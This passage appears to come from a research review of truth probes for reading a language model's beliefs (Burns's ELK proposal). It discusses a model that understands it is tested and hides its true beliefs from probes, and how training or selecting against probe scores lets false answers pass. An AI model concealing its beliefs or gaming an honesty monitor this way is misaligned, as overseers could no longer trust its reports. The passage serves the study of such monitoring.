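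Another reader suggested choosing the feature that is most consistent across chains of reasoning. If a feature marks "P" and "if P then Q" as true, it should also mark Q as true. A more intelligent system should make fewer such mistakes, so GPT-n's own beliefs should be more consistent than its representation of human beliefs. This may be right for large bodies of knowledge, but not for every task. The people who labelled the blog posts in Wen and colleagues' study were perfectly consistent, but they were right on only 53.8% of the training examples.

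### Training a model against its probe

Burns assumed that GPT-n would not actively obscure its representations. Some readers doubted this would hold for a model that understands it is being tested. Such a model might represent only what a human would believe whenever the truth could count against it. A probe can also fail on a model without this understanding if developers use the probe's output as a training signal.

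A probe works because a certain direction in the model's activations happens to track what the model takes to be true. Ordinary training doesn't require this correlation to hold. If developers reward the model for a high score on the probe, training can raise the score by making the model's statements true, or by changing the activations so that false statements score highly too. Both changes earn the same reward, so training may favour whichever is easier. The score would then rise whether or not the model had become more honest, so it would no longer be evidence of honesty.

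Weaker kinds of selection have a similar effect. Suppose a probe wrongly accepts 1% of false answers. If a developer generates 100 independent false answers and keeps the one that scores highest, there is a 63% chance that the probe will accept it. Choosing among several versions of a model by their probe scores is also a form of selection, even if nobody trains on the scores directly.

In the discussion of Burns's plan, one reader regretted that it depended on incidental properties of neural networks, and thought that a full solution to ELK should withstand direct training against its output. They thought a less robust probe could still be useful for testing other methods, as long as nobody optimised against it too hard. Burns accepted that his proposal was not robust enough, but argued that reading the beliefs of a model that has not been optimised against the probe is a natural part of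 the problem and contains much of its difficulty.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* and Duan reported that chat training and ordinary fine-tuning can disturb the representations that probes read, even though neither is aimed at a probe. Training that directly rewards a probe's score would probably do more harm, because it would push the representations in a particular direction.

### What tests on larger models show so far

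Most of the evidence on model size is favourable to probes, with some exceptions. Marks and Tegmark, Bao and colleagues, and Canavan and colleagues all found that their probes did better in larger or more capable models. Kumar first saw a decline in the largest Gemma 3 model, but it mostly disappeared when he changed his procedure.

These results are evidence against the idea that representations of truth inevitably become harder to read as models grow, but they are much weaker evidence about models that know more than people. In all of these studies, the researchers had correct labels for the test questions, so a probe that found a feature for what well-informed people believe would have scored about as well as one that found a feature for truth. Probes may do better on larger models simply because those models represent human knowledge more clearly. Burns guessed that the models of 2022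 had only a feature for roughly what a human would say is true, and that a separate feature for the model's own belief would appear later. If so, success on smaller models would not show that a method can distinguish between these two features.

Mallen and colleagues separated a model's knowledge from its output, and Google tested misuse probes on a commercial model, but in both cases people could label the test examples.
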